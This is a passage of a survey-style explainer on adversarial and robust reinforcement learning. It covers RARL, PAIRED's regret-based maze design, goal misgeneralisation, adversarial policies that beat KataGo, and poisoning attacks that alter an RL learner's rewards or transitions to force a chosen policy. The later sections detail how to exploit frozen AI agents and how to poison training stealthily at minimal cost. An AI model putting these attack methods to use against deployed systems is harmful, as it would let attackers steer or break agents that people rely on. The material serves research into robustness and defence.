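| Inverted pendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
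| Half-cheetah (two legs and a torso) | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

RARL's best policy did about 7% better on the half-cheetah and 8% better on the walker, but slightly worse on the swimmer and the hopper. RARL's advantage is clearer across all 50 policies, where its average return was higher on all four of the harder tasks. Its advantage without disturbances therefore came partly from producing fewer bad policies.

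The more important tests changed the robot after training. During training, the mass was 4.89 for the pendulum, 6.36 for the half-cheetah and 3.53 for both the hopper and the walker, which are the simulator's standard values. When Pinto and colleagues varied the mass of the pendulum or of the robot's torso, RARL's policies maintained their returns much better than the ordinary ones. When they changed the friction instead, the ordinary policies' returns fell sharply, while RARL's were more resilient. When they changed both, RARL did better for most combinations on the hopper and the half-cheetah. They present these results only as graphs, so the size of the advantage is hard to compare with that of later methods.

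"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) also tested each finished policy against a newly trained adversary. RARL's policies again did better, but they had an advantage because they had already been trained against similar adversaries.

### How the training loop can go wrong

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tested the alternating loop on a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. Its state is a single number x, which the agent tries to keep near zero. The agent's action is −K times x and the adversary's is −L times x, so training only has to find the two numbers K and L. In their example, the next state is the current one multiplied by

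2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L.

The system is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1, because x then shrinks towards zero. Otherwise x does not shrink and may grow without limit. At each step the agent's penalty is x² plus the square of its own action, minus about 2.07 times the square of the adversary's action. The last term penalizes the adversary for large actions.

Suppose training starts with K = −4.6 and no disturbance (L = 0). The factor is 0.63, so the system is stable. If K stays fixed while the adversary learns, the factor approaches 1 as L rises towards 2.47, and the agent's total cost grows without limit. The adversary therefore has no best value of L, and its updates push the system into instability.

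A more cautious starting point, K = −6.6, avoids this failure, and the adversary has a best response, L ≈ −2.56. But if L then stays fixed while the agent learns, the agent's updates also destabilise the system. With L fixed, the adversary pushes harder as x grows, and the penalty on that effort is subtracted from the agent's cost. The agent can therefore lower its cost without limit by letting x decay more and more slowly, which exploits the adversary's fixed rule instead of making the agent more robust.

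Zhang and colleagues propose a loop that avoids both problems. It starts with a value of K that keeps the system stable even against the adversary's best response, and it computes that best response in full before each small change to K. This makes the agent a leader whose follower always best responds, as in a robust MDP. They prove that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, the loop reaches the equilibrium and keeps the system stable throughout. They also give a method for finding a suitable starting K. In their simulations, simpler loops usually worked from such a start too, although some failed. The analysis shows that RARL's loop can fail even with exact calculations, but not how often it fails on robots like those of Pinto and colleagues.

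Later work tried to restrain the adversary. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, point out that when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable policy. Training against such an adversary can even reduce robustness. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) makes the protagonist the leader and gives the adversary a mixture of two extreme objectives, so that the environments it creates are difficult but solvable. The method outperformed both robust and non-robust alternatives on two tasks.

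### Training against a single adversary

Even a training loop that runs smoothly can prepare the agent for the wrong thing. In the fork example from the discussion of robust MDPs, configuration 2 is worst for a robot that goes left, so an adversary would choose it. The robot would then learn to go right, the adversary would switch to configuration 1, and the robot would go back to going left. Neither side would settle, because the only equilibrium requires both to randomize between their options.

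Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, note that most earlier methods train a single adversary, which cannot represent such a mixture. They describe a robot learning to walk east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push against it at every step and may fall over when the wind stops. Adding random noise to the wind's force hardly helps. With a little noise, the robot can still counteract the average force, and with a lot, it learns that the gusts cancel out. In both cases, it doesn't learn that a strong, steady wind could come from either side.

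Robustness via Adversary Populations (RAP) trains several adversaries at once and picks one at random for each episode. If a walking robot learns to counteract a wind from the north, an adversary that creates a wind from the south can exploit this. The robot does not know which adversary it will meet, so it has to walk in a way that copes with both. RAP relies on the adversaries' different random starting points and the randomness of learning to keep them diverse, and does not reward them for differing from one another.

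An agent's return is a poor guide to whether this kind of training is working, because a high return can result from a weak adversary, and a low one could mean that the adversary is strong or that the agent is bad. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore chose their training settings by testing on robots with altered physics. For the hopper, they multiplied mass and friction by factors between 0.7 and 1.3. For the half-cheetah and a four-legged "ant", the factors were 0.5 to 1.5 for mass and 0.1 to 0.9 for friction. They then tested the final policies on eight further combinations.

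Training against a single adversary did not consistently make the policy more robust, and new adversaries could easily exploit the resulting policy. Training against a population of adversaries (RAP) improved robustness on all three robots. RAP was also competitive with domain randomisation, in which the designer randomly varies the environment within a chosen range during training. This was a demanding comparison because domain randomisation trained on the same ranges of mass and friction that the test settings came from.

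*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) continues work on the variant that Vinitsky and colleagues used, in which the adversary interferes with the agent's actions instead of pushing on chosen parts of its body.

### Why the worst environment can be a bad teacher

RARL needs a limit on the adversary's force, and for some environments no suitable limit exists. In a maze, a single wall can make the goal unreachable. *Learning to Design Games* (2018), a forerunner, gave the environment a reward opposed to the agent's, and an adversary with that reward would gain by placing such a wall.

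In this line of research, a level is one complete configuration of the environment, such as one maze. Suppose an adversary can choose from three levels.

| Level | Best possible return | Agent's return | Level regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (unsolvable) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

An adversary that minimises the agent's return chooses A, where the agent gets 0 whatever it does and so learns nothing. The last column gives the level regret, which is the best achievable return in a level minus the agent's return in it. (This differs from the learning regret of earlier sections, which adds up losses over many rounds.) An adversary that maximises level regret chooses B, where the agent has the most to gain. If the agent's return in B rises to 0.95, the regret there falls to 0.05 and the adversary switches to C.

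In symbols, the level regret of a policy π in level θ is

G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the expected return. A minimax-regret policy is one whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) compares this goal with two others. A policy that maximises its worst return may miss a large gain to avoid a small loss. Suppose one policy returns 0 in both of two levels and another returns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. The first policy has the better worst return, but its largest regret is 100, compared with 1 for the second.

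A policy that maximises average return may still fail badly in some levels. In another of their examples, a steady policy returns 75 in each of five levels. Five other policies each return 100 in four levels and 0 in the remaining level, a different one for each policy. They average 80, so domain randomisation favours them. The steady policy has a regret of 25 in every level, while each of the others has a regret of 100 in the level where it fails.

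Dennis and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, and the returns within each group differ by less than the gap between the groups. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then a minimax-regret policy does too. The result depends on excluding policies that randomise. An agent that picked one of the five gambling policies at random would have an expected return of 80 in every level, for a regret of only 20, but it would still fail one time in five.

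### How PAIRED builds mazes

In practice, nobody knows the best possible return in a newly generated maze. PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, estimates it with a second agent called the antagonist. Each round of training has three steps.

1. The adversary builds a maze. On a grid with 169 free squares, it places the agent's starting point, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks.
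2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the same maze several times. They see only a small area around them, so they have to explore.
3. The algorithm takes the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return as its estimate of the regret. It trains the adversary and the antagonist to increase this number and the protagonist to reduce it.

If neither agent can reach the goal, the estimate is zero, so the adversary gains nothing from an impossible maze.

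The estimate is also higher for mazes that are only slightly too hard for the protagonist. An agent that reaches the goal after M of at most T steps earns 1 − 0.9M/T. With T = 250, for example, an antagonist earns 0.964 for solving one maze in 10 steps and 0.64 for solving another in 100. If the protagonist fails both, the easier maze gives the higher regret. Once the protagonist can solve that maze, the adversary has to build a harder one.

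Dennis and colleagues tested the trained protagonists on hand-designed mazes not used in training. Each method had five training runs, with ten attempts per run.

| Training method | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Adversary that minimises return | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 0% | 0% |

They also repeated the comparison on the hopper, with adversaries that applied extra torque to its joints. Over 300 rounds, the torque limit rose from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength. After that, the adversary that minimised return kept the robot's reward at zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible, and the resulting policy coped better with changed physical conditions.

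### What the equilibrium guarantees

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy if no learner can do better by changing only its own policy, and if the adversary and antagonist cannot do better by changing theirs together. They treat the adversary and antagonist as one player whose reward is the estimated regret. The protagonist's reward is the negative of that estimate, so this is a two-player zero-sum game and the minimax theorem applies.

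The second condition rules out some useless equilibria. Suppose the adversary always chooses level A, which is unsolvable, and both agents have the same poor policy, which would earn 0.4 in level B. Neither agent can improve its result in A, and the adversary gains nothing by switching to B, because both agents would score the same there. No learner can do better by changing alone, although the protagonist has learned nothing. The adversary and the antagonist could do better by changing together, if the adversary chose B and the antagonist learned to earn 1.0 in it.

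Without the second condition, the theory guarantees only that, in equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level, since it could otherwise copy the antagonist's policy. If the antagonist performs badly, the protagonist may too. Neither result shows that training reaches an equilibrium, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge.

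### When the estimate of regret fails

The accuracy of PAIRED's regret estimate depends on how well the antagonist plays. If the antagonist earns 0.5 in level B and the protagonist earns 0.4, the estimate is 0.1, although the true regret is 0.6. The adversary then gains no more by choosing B than by choosing C.

Chance also makes the estimate less reliable, because the antagonist's score varies between attempts for reasons the protagonist can neither see nor influence. In the experiments on how complex the agents' behaviour became, PAIRED worked better when both agents trained on their ordinary rewards and only the adversary used the regret. For the tests on new mazes, however, Dennis and colleagues used agents trained on the regret.

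The adversary can also get stuck at the start of training. In one version, it chose what to put in each of the 169 squares, in order. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the untrained adversary mostly produced impossible mazes, so both agents scored zero and the adversary received no information about how to improve. The mazes that agents learned to solve had paths averaging about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the standard version.

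*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem that would remain even with a perfect estimate of regret. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors and the agent cannot tell which. An agent that knew would earn 1, but this one can earn only 0.5 on average, so its regret never falls below 0.5. If the agent also has a regret of 0.3 in an ordinary maze that it could learn to solve, the adversary keeps choosing the doors and the agent never practises the maze.

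Beukman and colleagues refine the objective so that the agent looks for a minimax-regret policy that also does well in the other levels. In their experiments, agents trained with the ordinary objective stopped improving too early, while those trained with their algorithm, ReMiDi, continued to learn. Grand-Clément's tie-breaking rule for robust policies has a similar purpose to the refined objective.

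### Regret and the wrong goal

An agent can handle new environments skilfully and still do the wrong thing. Suppose a simulated mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. It may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse navigates easily to the corner and ignores the cheese. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and "go to the corner" is a proxy goal.

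Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, examined whether a regret-maximising adversary can prevent goal misgeneralisation. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal can perform poorly on the true goal. In the mouse example, these are mostly levels where the cheese is away from the corner.

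Their first theorem shows why ordinary training is vulnerable. Let the best return in each maze be 1, and suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in those mazes and nothing in the rest, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum could therefore produce this mouse, which may fail every time if the cheese is never in the corner after deployment. The theorem does not show that this outcome is likely.

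An adversary that maximises regret would choose one of the rare mazes, where the mouse's regret is close to 1. By the second theorem, a policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is also within ε of the best possible return after deployment, however often each level occurs. The theorem assumes that the agent can see which level it is in, so an ideal policy would have no regret in any level. A policy within ε of that ideal therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level, and hence on average over any mixture of levels.

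This result also assumes that the designer can generate distinguishing levels, although nobody has to identify them in advance. The reward must be correct in those levels, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge may not be true in unusual cases. The adversary must also find the levels with the highest regret, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far it falls short.

The experiments used three small grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse needed keys to open chests. Most of the training levels in that world had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense. The test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that kept collecting keys wasted time.

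Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomisation with two newer regret-based methods, neither of which trains an antagonist. Robust prioritised level replay (PLR⊥) draws random levels and keeps those with the highest estimated regret for further practice. ACCEL also makes small random changes to levels and keeps the changed levels that have high regret.

The practical version of each method estimated the regret in a level by subtracting the agent's current average return from the highest return it had ever achieved there. A second version used an algorithm that solved the level to compute the true best return, which is feasible in a small grid world but rarely elsewhere.

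- Domain randomisation pursued the proxy goal until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing in the corner and key tasks. In the dish task, 1% was enough to prevent this.
- In the corner task, all the regret-based methods learned the true goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer.
- ACCEL with the true best return worked in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%.
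- In the key task, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomisation.

The last result follows from how regret is estimated in practice. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one. If it still opens one on each attempt, its estimated regret is zero, although it could open two more. The distinguishing levels in this task had so few chests that the agent was especially unlikely to get a high return by chance, so the adversary overlooked the levels that the agent most needed to practise.

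These results are encouraging, but they come from small simulated worlds and do not establish that the method works for more capable systems. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that more capable learning systems should also make better adversaries, which would help find rare levels. They also cite a warning from Ngo and co-authors that making an agent more capable in new situations without correcting its goal could make the outcome worse.

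### An adversary with limited powers

The designer of a training adversary decides what it can change, and that choice can determine whether the training works. In the main experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralisation even when none of the original training levels were distinguishing. A designer who does not know the proxy goal might not think to allow the necessary edit.

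Vinitsky and colleagues note a similar limit in their own method. An adversary that can only add to the agent's actions cannot reproduce every change in mass or friction. A real attacker may also be able to do things the training adversary could not, such as alter the robot's sensor readings. Training against forces on the robot's foot does not guarantee protection against such an attack.

The designer also chooses the adversary's reward. A regret-maximising adversary gains nothing by choosing an unsolvable level, but a real attacker who wants the agent to fail would. In level A, the agent has zero regret and zero return, so a minimax-regret policy does not guarantee a minimum return. A robust policy does, though here that minimum is zero.

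A training adversary stops learning when training ends, whereas a real one can study the finished agent and look for remaining weaknesses. Vinitsky and colleagues trained policies against a single adversary, and new adversaries found weaknesses in them.

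## Opponents trained to defeat strong Go programs

An opponent is part of the agent's environment, and a finished agent is a fixed part of its opponent's. As in each phase of RARL, the opponent therefore faces an ordinary MDP. If the agent's policy π takes action b in state s with probability π(b | s), the transition model of this MDP is

P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b),

where a is the opponent's action and the sum runs over the agent's actions b. A standard learning algorithm can then search for a best response. Researchers call the result an adversarial policy if it wins by making one particular agent, the victim, play badly.

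Programs for games such as Go ought to be hard to attack in this way because they learn by self-play, in which a program plays against a copy of itself. Idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, and in a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum return against any opponent.

### Winning without standing up

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained opponents to beat existing AI players, the victims, in simulated robot games. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had trained the victims by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversarial policy for only 20 million, with a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing. The attacker could observe the victim's actions but not its network's parameters.

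The adversarial blocker won 86% of its games without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner, replacing its view of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
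| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Masking the runner's view of the blocker made it lose more often to a normal blocker but almost never to the adversarial one. The attack therefore worked through what the runner saw rather than through physical interference. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

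The attack was less reliable in sumo wrestling, where a player that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary did worse than normal opponents against two other victims. The adversary did even worse when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies, because these had fewer joints and so gave it fewer ways to influence what the victim saw.

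Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runner, they found a new blocker that won at least as often, this time by tripping the runner. These victims played below human level, so a more capable agent might still have been safe.

### The attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked a much stronger victim, KataGo, which was the best publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead. The usual measure of search is the number of visits, roughly how many positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any human with about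 128 or more visits per move.

The attacker had gray-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's parameters. During games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its training differed from self-play in three ways.

- It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.
- When its search looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
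- It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, with more search, as its win rate rose.

The first successful attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo without search passed when it expected to win by about 135 points on average, although it was about to lose by 86 under the scoring rules in use. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and this attacker lost every test game. The rule also created a weakness, because passing is sometimes the right move, and another attacker learned to set up positions where it was.

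Repeating the attack on the patched program produced a quite different strategy, which also worked on KataGo without the patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Search helps, but a single move at 10 million visits can take over an hour on good consumer hardware. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost, it failed to find a correct move even with a billion visits.

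Training the attacker took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one V100 graphics processor (GPU). Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, based on a minimum estimate for KataGo. A later, higher estimate for KataGo lowers the share to 10%. About half the attacker's training would have been enough for a 94% win rate at 4,096 visits.

### A strategy that people can copy

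In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker builds a small group and gets KataGo to surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as even an amateur would, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, often until the last move before the capture.

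The attacker beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals, but the attacker otherwise plays Go poorly. It ranked as a novice on a public server, and a novice among the researchers beat it.

A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and learned to play the strategy without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, which is a very large advantage.

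The trained attacker did not transfer as well to other programs. Without further training, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both also superhuman. These wins are significant because even the best humans almost never beat these programs, but the attacker's learned moves were evidently fitted to KataGo. The general strategy was not specific to KataGo, since the expert also beat Leela Zero with it, and other people have since used it against ELF OpenGo and further programs.

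### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the ring was already forming. After some months of this training, the original attacker won none of 50 games at 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new version, and it then won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

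Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two alternatives. In the first alternative, they trained KataGo against the current attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, over nine rounds. The second tested whether the vulnerability came from the type of neural network. Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring areas of the board. KataGo's developer suspected that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

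They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The last column includes the cost of any earlier attacker from which training started.

| Defended program | Attacker | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New strategy without a ring | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
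| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

The last figure looks high because the transformer program had little training, about 560 GPU-days, while adapting the original attacker to it took about 410 GPU-days. Even without adaptation, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, so the use of convolutional networks cannot fully explain the vulnerability.

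All three defences failed, but the first two made attacks harder. The new strategy, which doesn't use a ring, made KataGo give away two stones for no reason. It worked much less well when KataGo searched more, as did the separately trained attacker. Against the program that had been through nine rounds, only the last attacker in the series did well when the program searched a lot.

Over the nine rounds, training the defender against known attacks took only an eighteenth as much computing as training the attackers. But each defence covered little beyond the attacks in its training. The rings differed in size, position and what lay inside them. A person who could deal with one could deal with them all, but KataGo had to learn each variation almost from scratch.

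### Why self-play left the weakness in place

If the players draw lots for colours, an equilibrium policy wins at least half its games on average against any opponent. An attacker wins 97% of its games against KataGo, so KataGo falls at least 47 percentage points short of that guarantee. This doesn't contradict the theorem about equilibrium, because KataGo never reached an equilibrium.

Go has around 10¹⁷² possible states, far too many for training to cover. KataGo had trained on about 57 million games, and in states outside those games it relies on its network to generalise. Self-play also produces a narrow range of states, those that two similar, competent players reach. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo misjudged the positions in the passing attack because they were so unlike its training games.

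More self-play does not necessarily fill such gaps. Suppose a trap takes ten moves to set, each of which looks slightly bad. A copy of the program that tries only one or two of them falls behind, so training discourages them. The other copy then never faces the trap, so it never learns to avoid it. The pair has reached only a local equilibrium, in which small changes do not help but a larger one would.

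Two results from Tseng and colleagues fit this account. When they started an attacker from KataGo's own network instead of a weak or random one, the attacker's win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, although it might have risen later. Their transformer program also did not become less vulnerable to the ring as it grew stronger through self-play.

They suggested training against a varied population of opponents, or aiming more directly at an equilibrium, but did not test either approach. Training against a population helped the simulated robots of Vinitsky and colleagues, but an opponent in Go has far more strategies to choose from.

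### Is a frozen victim a fair test?

A critic could reply that these experiments overstate the risk. The KataGo attacker played about a million games against a victim that could not learn from them, and it could run the victim's network at any time. A company that keeps its program on its own servers could limit the number of games, look for suspicious play or update the program after a loss. The weakness was also hard to find by accident. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited the weakness before them.

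This argument holds up well for the effort needed to find a weakness, but much less well for the effort needed to use one. The expert who won 14 of 15 games did not need to query his opponent's network or practise against it a million times. An attacker can do the long search on an open program and then use the result against a closed one, at least when the two share the weakness.

Freezing the model is also realistic. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then stop training it, so that retraining does not introduce new faults. This protects against accidents, but it also lets an attacker target a model that does not change.

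Updates make KataGo harder to attack. Tseng and colleagues trained one attacker against a series of KataGo releases over several months, and it won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. After KataGo's developer added positions from the attacker's games to the training data, its win rate fell to 3% against the May 2024 version. Beating that version required adapting an older attacker, which took about 290 GPU-days, roughly an eighth of what the original attack took. Tseng and colleagues also propose a defence in which the victim keeps learning while the attacker trains, but they did not test it.

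Finding weaknesses may also come to require less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the KataGo attack's combination of reinforcement learning and tree search as computationally demanding and presents a faster alternative, MADRID, which searches for varied situations in which an agent fails, without training an attacker. To exploit such a situation, an opponent would still have to bring it about in a game, which took most of the KataGo attacker's skill.

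## Steering a learner to a chosen behaviour

The attackers in the Go experiments wanted KataGo to lose and did not mind which mistake it made. A configurator can instead aim for a particular policy and alter the environment until the learner adopts it. A thief might want a delivery robot to use a certain alley, a teacher might want a pupil to check every answer, and a city might want drivers to avoid the centre. In each case the agent's skill at learning helps the configurator, because a learner that reliably finds the best policy for its environment will also do so when the environment is altered.

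### The smallest change that works

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, study this problem as an attack on training. Poisoning means corrupting what a system learns from, rather than feeding misleading inputs to a system that is already trained. The attacker knows the original rewards R̄ and transition model P̄, and wants the learner to adopt a target policy π†. It alters either the rewards or the transitions to make π† the best policy, changing as little as possible to avoid detection.

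The task has no end, so Rakhsha and colleagues judge a policy π by ρ(π), its average reward per step in the long run. For an attack on rewards, the problem is to

minimise ‖R̂ − R̄‖ₚ subject to ρ(π†, R̂) ≥ ρ(π, R̂) + ε for every other policy π.

R̂ stands for the poisoned rewards. The margin ε gives the target policy a clear lead, so the attack does not depend on how the learner breaks ties. The norm ‖R̂ − R̄‖ₚ measures how much the attacker changes the rewards. It is the sum of the absolute changes when p = 1, the Euclidean distance when p = 2, and the largest absolute change when p = ∞.

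In an example with one state, action a gives a reward of 1.0, the target action b gives 0.6, and the margin is 0.1. The attacker has to close the gap of 0.4 and add the margin, so the reduction in a and the increase in b must add up to 0.5. Splitting this evenly minimises the Euclidean distance between the original and altered rewards. The new rewards are then 0.75 for a and 0.85 for b, and the distance is √(0.25² + 0.25²), or about 0.35. Lowering a alone by 0.5 would give a distance of 0.5.

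### Rewards are easier to poison than transitions

With many states, there are too many alternative policies to check one by one. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that it is enough for the target policy to outperform its "neighbours", the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. With 100 states and two actions in each, there are 100 neighbours.

For a neighbour that takes action a in state s, the key quantity is

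χ(s, a) = max { 0, [ρ(neighbour) − ρ(π†) + ε] / μ(s) },

where μ(s) is the share of time that the neighbour policy spends in s. This is how far the attacker would have to lower the reward for a if they changed nothing else. Dividing by μ(s) matters because a rarely visited state has little effect on the average. If the learner spends a tenth of its time in a state, shifting its average reward by 0.05 takes a change of 0.5 there.

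The attack on rewards always has a solution, since the attacker can lower the reward for every unwanted action as far as necessary. The problem is also convex, so standard software finds the cheapest attack efficiently. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the cost is at most ‖χ‖ₚ and at least α/2 times the largest value of χ, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when different states and actions lead to similar next states. In the one-state example α is 1 and χ is 0.5 for action a, so the cost must lie between 0.25 and 0.5. (In practice the attacker may have less freedom. If the rewards are ratings from one to five stars, for example, nobody can lower them below one.)

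An attacker cannot always steer a learner by changing transitions. In the one-state example, every action leads back to the same state, so the attacker has no other state to send the learner to. The attack also fails if all rewards are the same, because the learner's reward then doesn't depend on which state it reaches.

A machine that is either running or stopped gives a less extreme case. It earns 1 per step while it runs and nothing while it is stopped, and a stopped machine restarts with probability 0.5 at each step. While it runs, the agent chooses between a gentle setting, which keeps it running with probability 0.9, and a rough one, which keeps it running with probability 0.5. In the long run, the gentle setting earns about 0.83 per step and the rough one earns 0.5. An attacker who wants the agent to choose the rough setting with a margin of 0.1 can lower the gentle one's probability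 of keeping the machine running to 0.25, which reduces its long-run earnings to 0.4 per step. Even if the gentle setting stopped the machine every time, it would still earn about 0.33 per step, so this kind of sabotage cannot produce a margin above about 0.17.

The attacker could achieve more by also making the rough setting more reliable. That makes the problem non-convex in general, because the constraints multiply the transition probabilities by the shares of time spent in each state, and the attack changes both. If the attacker leaves the target policy's transitions unchanged, the problem becomes convex again and splits into a small problem for each unwanted action in each state. Rakhsha and colleagues construct such an attack by making unwanted actions lead more often to the state that is worst for an agent following the target policy. They prove that this works if the target policy's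 prospects are sufficiently better than those from that worst state.

### Poisoning a learner while it learns

So far the learner has received a complete model of the altered environment and planned in it. Rakhsha and colleagues call this the offline setting. In their online setting, the learner starts without a model and learns from experience, while the attacker can alter each reward or next state as it occurs.

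The attacker needs to know only that the learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, not which algorithm the learner uses. If all the feedback comes from a poisoned environment in which π† is best by a margin ε, every departure from π† adds to the learner's regret there, so a learner with low regret can depart from π† only rarely.

The offline attack that changes the rewards least can be a poor choice here. In the one-state example, the even split changes the reward for b as well as for a, so the attacker has to intervene every time the learner chooses b. If the attacker instead lowers only the reward for a, by 0.5, they intervene only when the learner tries a.

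If the learner's regret in the poisoned environment is 50 after 10,000 steps, and each choice of a adds 0.1 to it, the learner has chosen a 500 times. The even split would then have changed rewards by a total of 0.25 × 10,000 = 2,500, and the attack on a alone by 0.5 × 500 = 250. As the learner settles on b, the average change per step under the attack on a alone falls towards zero. That attack is also harder to notice, because every reward the learner receives for b is genuine.

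### A test with four states

Rakhsha and colleagues tested the attacks in an environment with four states in a line. Two states had a reward of 0.5, one had a reward of −0.5, and the reward of the remaining state varied between experiments. The agent could move left or right. Each move worked with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent ended up in a random state. The target policy was to go right in every state.

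| Type of attack | Time to compute, 4 states | Time to compute, 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, any change | 0.01 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Rewards, unwanted actions only | 0.0003 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| Transitions, any change | 3.3 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Transitions, unwanted actions only | 0.03 seconds | 1.2 seconds |

In the offline tests, attacks on rewards worked at every margin from 0 to 1, although larger margins required larger changes. Attacks on transitions became impossible above a margin of 0.85. Attacks that altered only the unwanted actions could require much larger changes than unrestricted attacks.

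The online tests reversed that ranking. They used a margin of 0.1 and targeted UCRL, a standard learning algorithm with low regret. Attacks that changed only unwanted actions made UCRL follow the target policy, and their average attack cost approached zero. When attacks also changed the target policy's rewards or transitions, the total attack cost grew in proportion to time.

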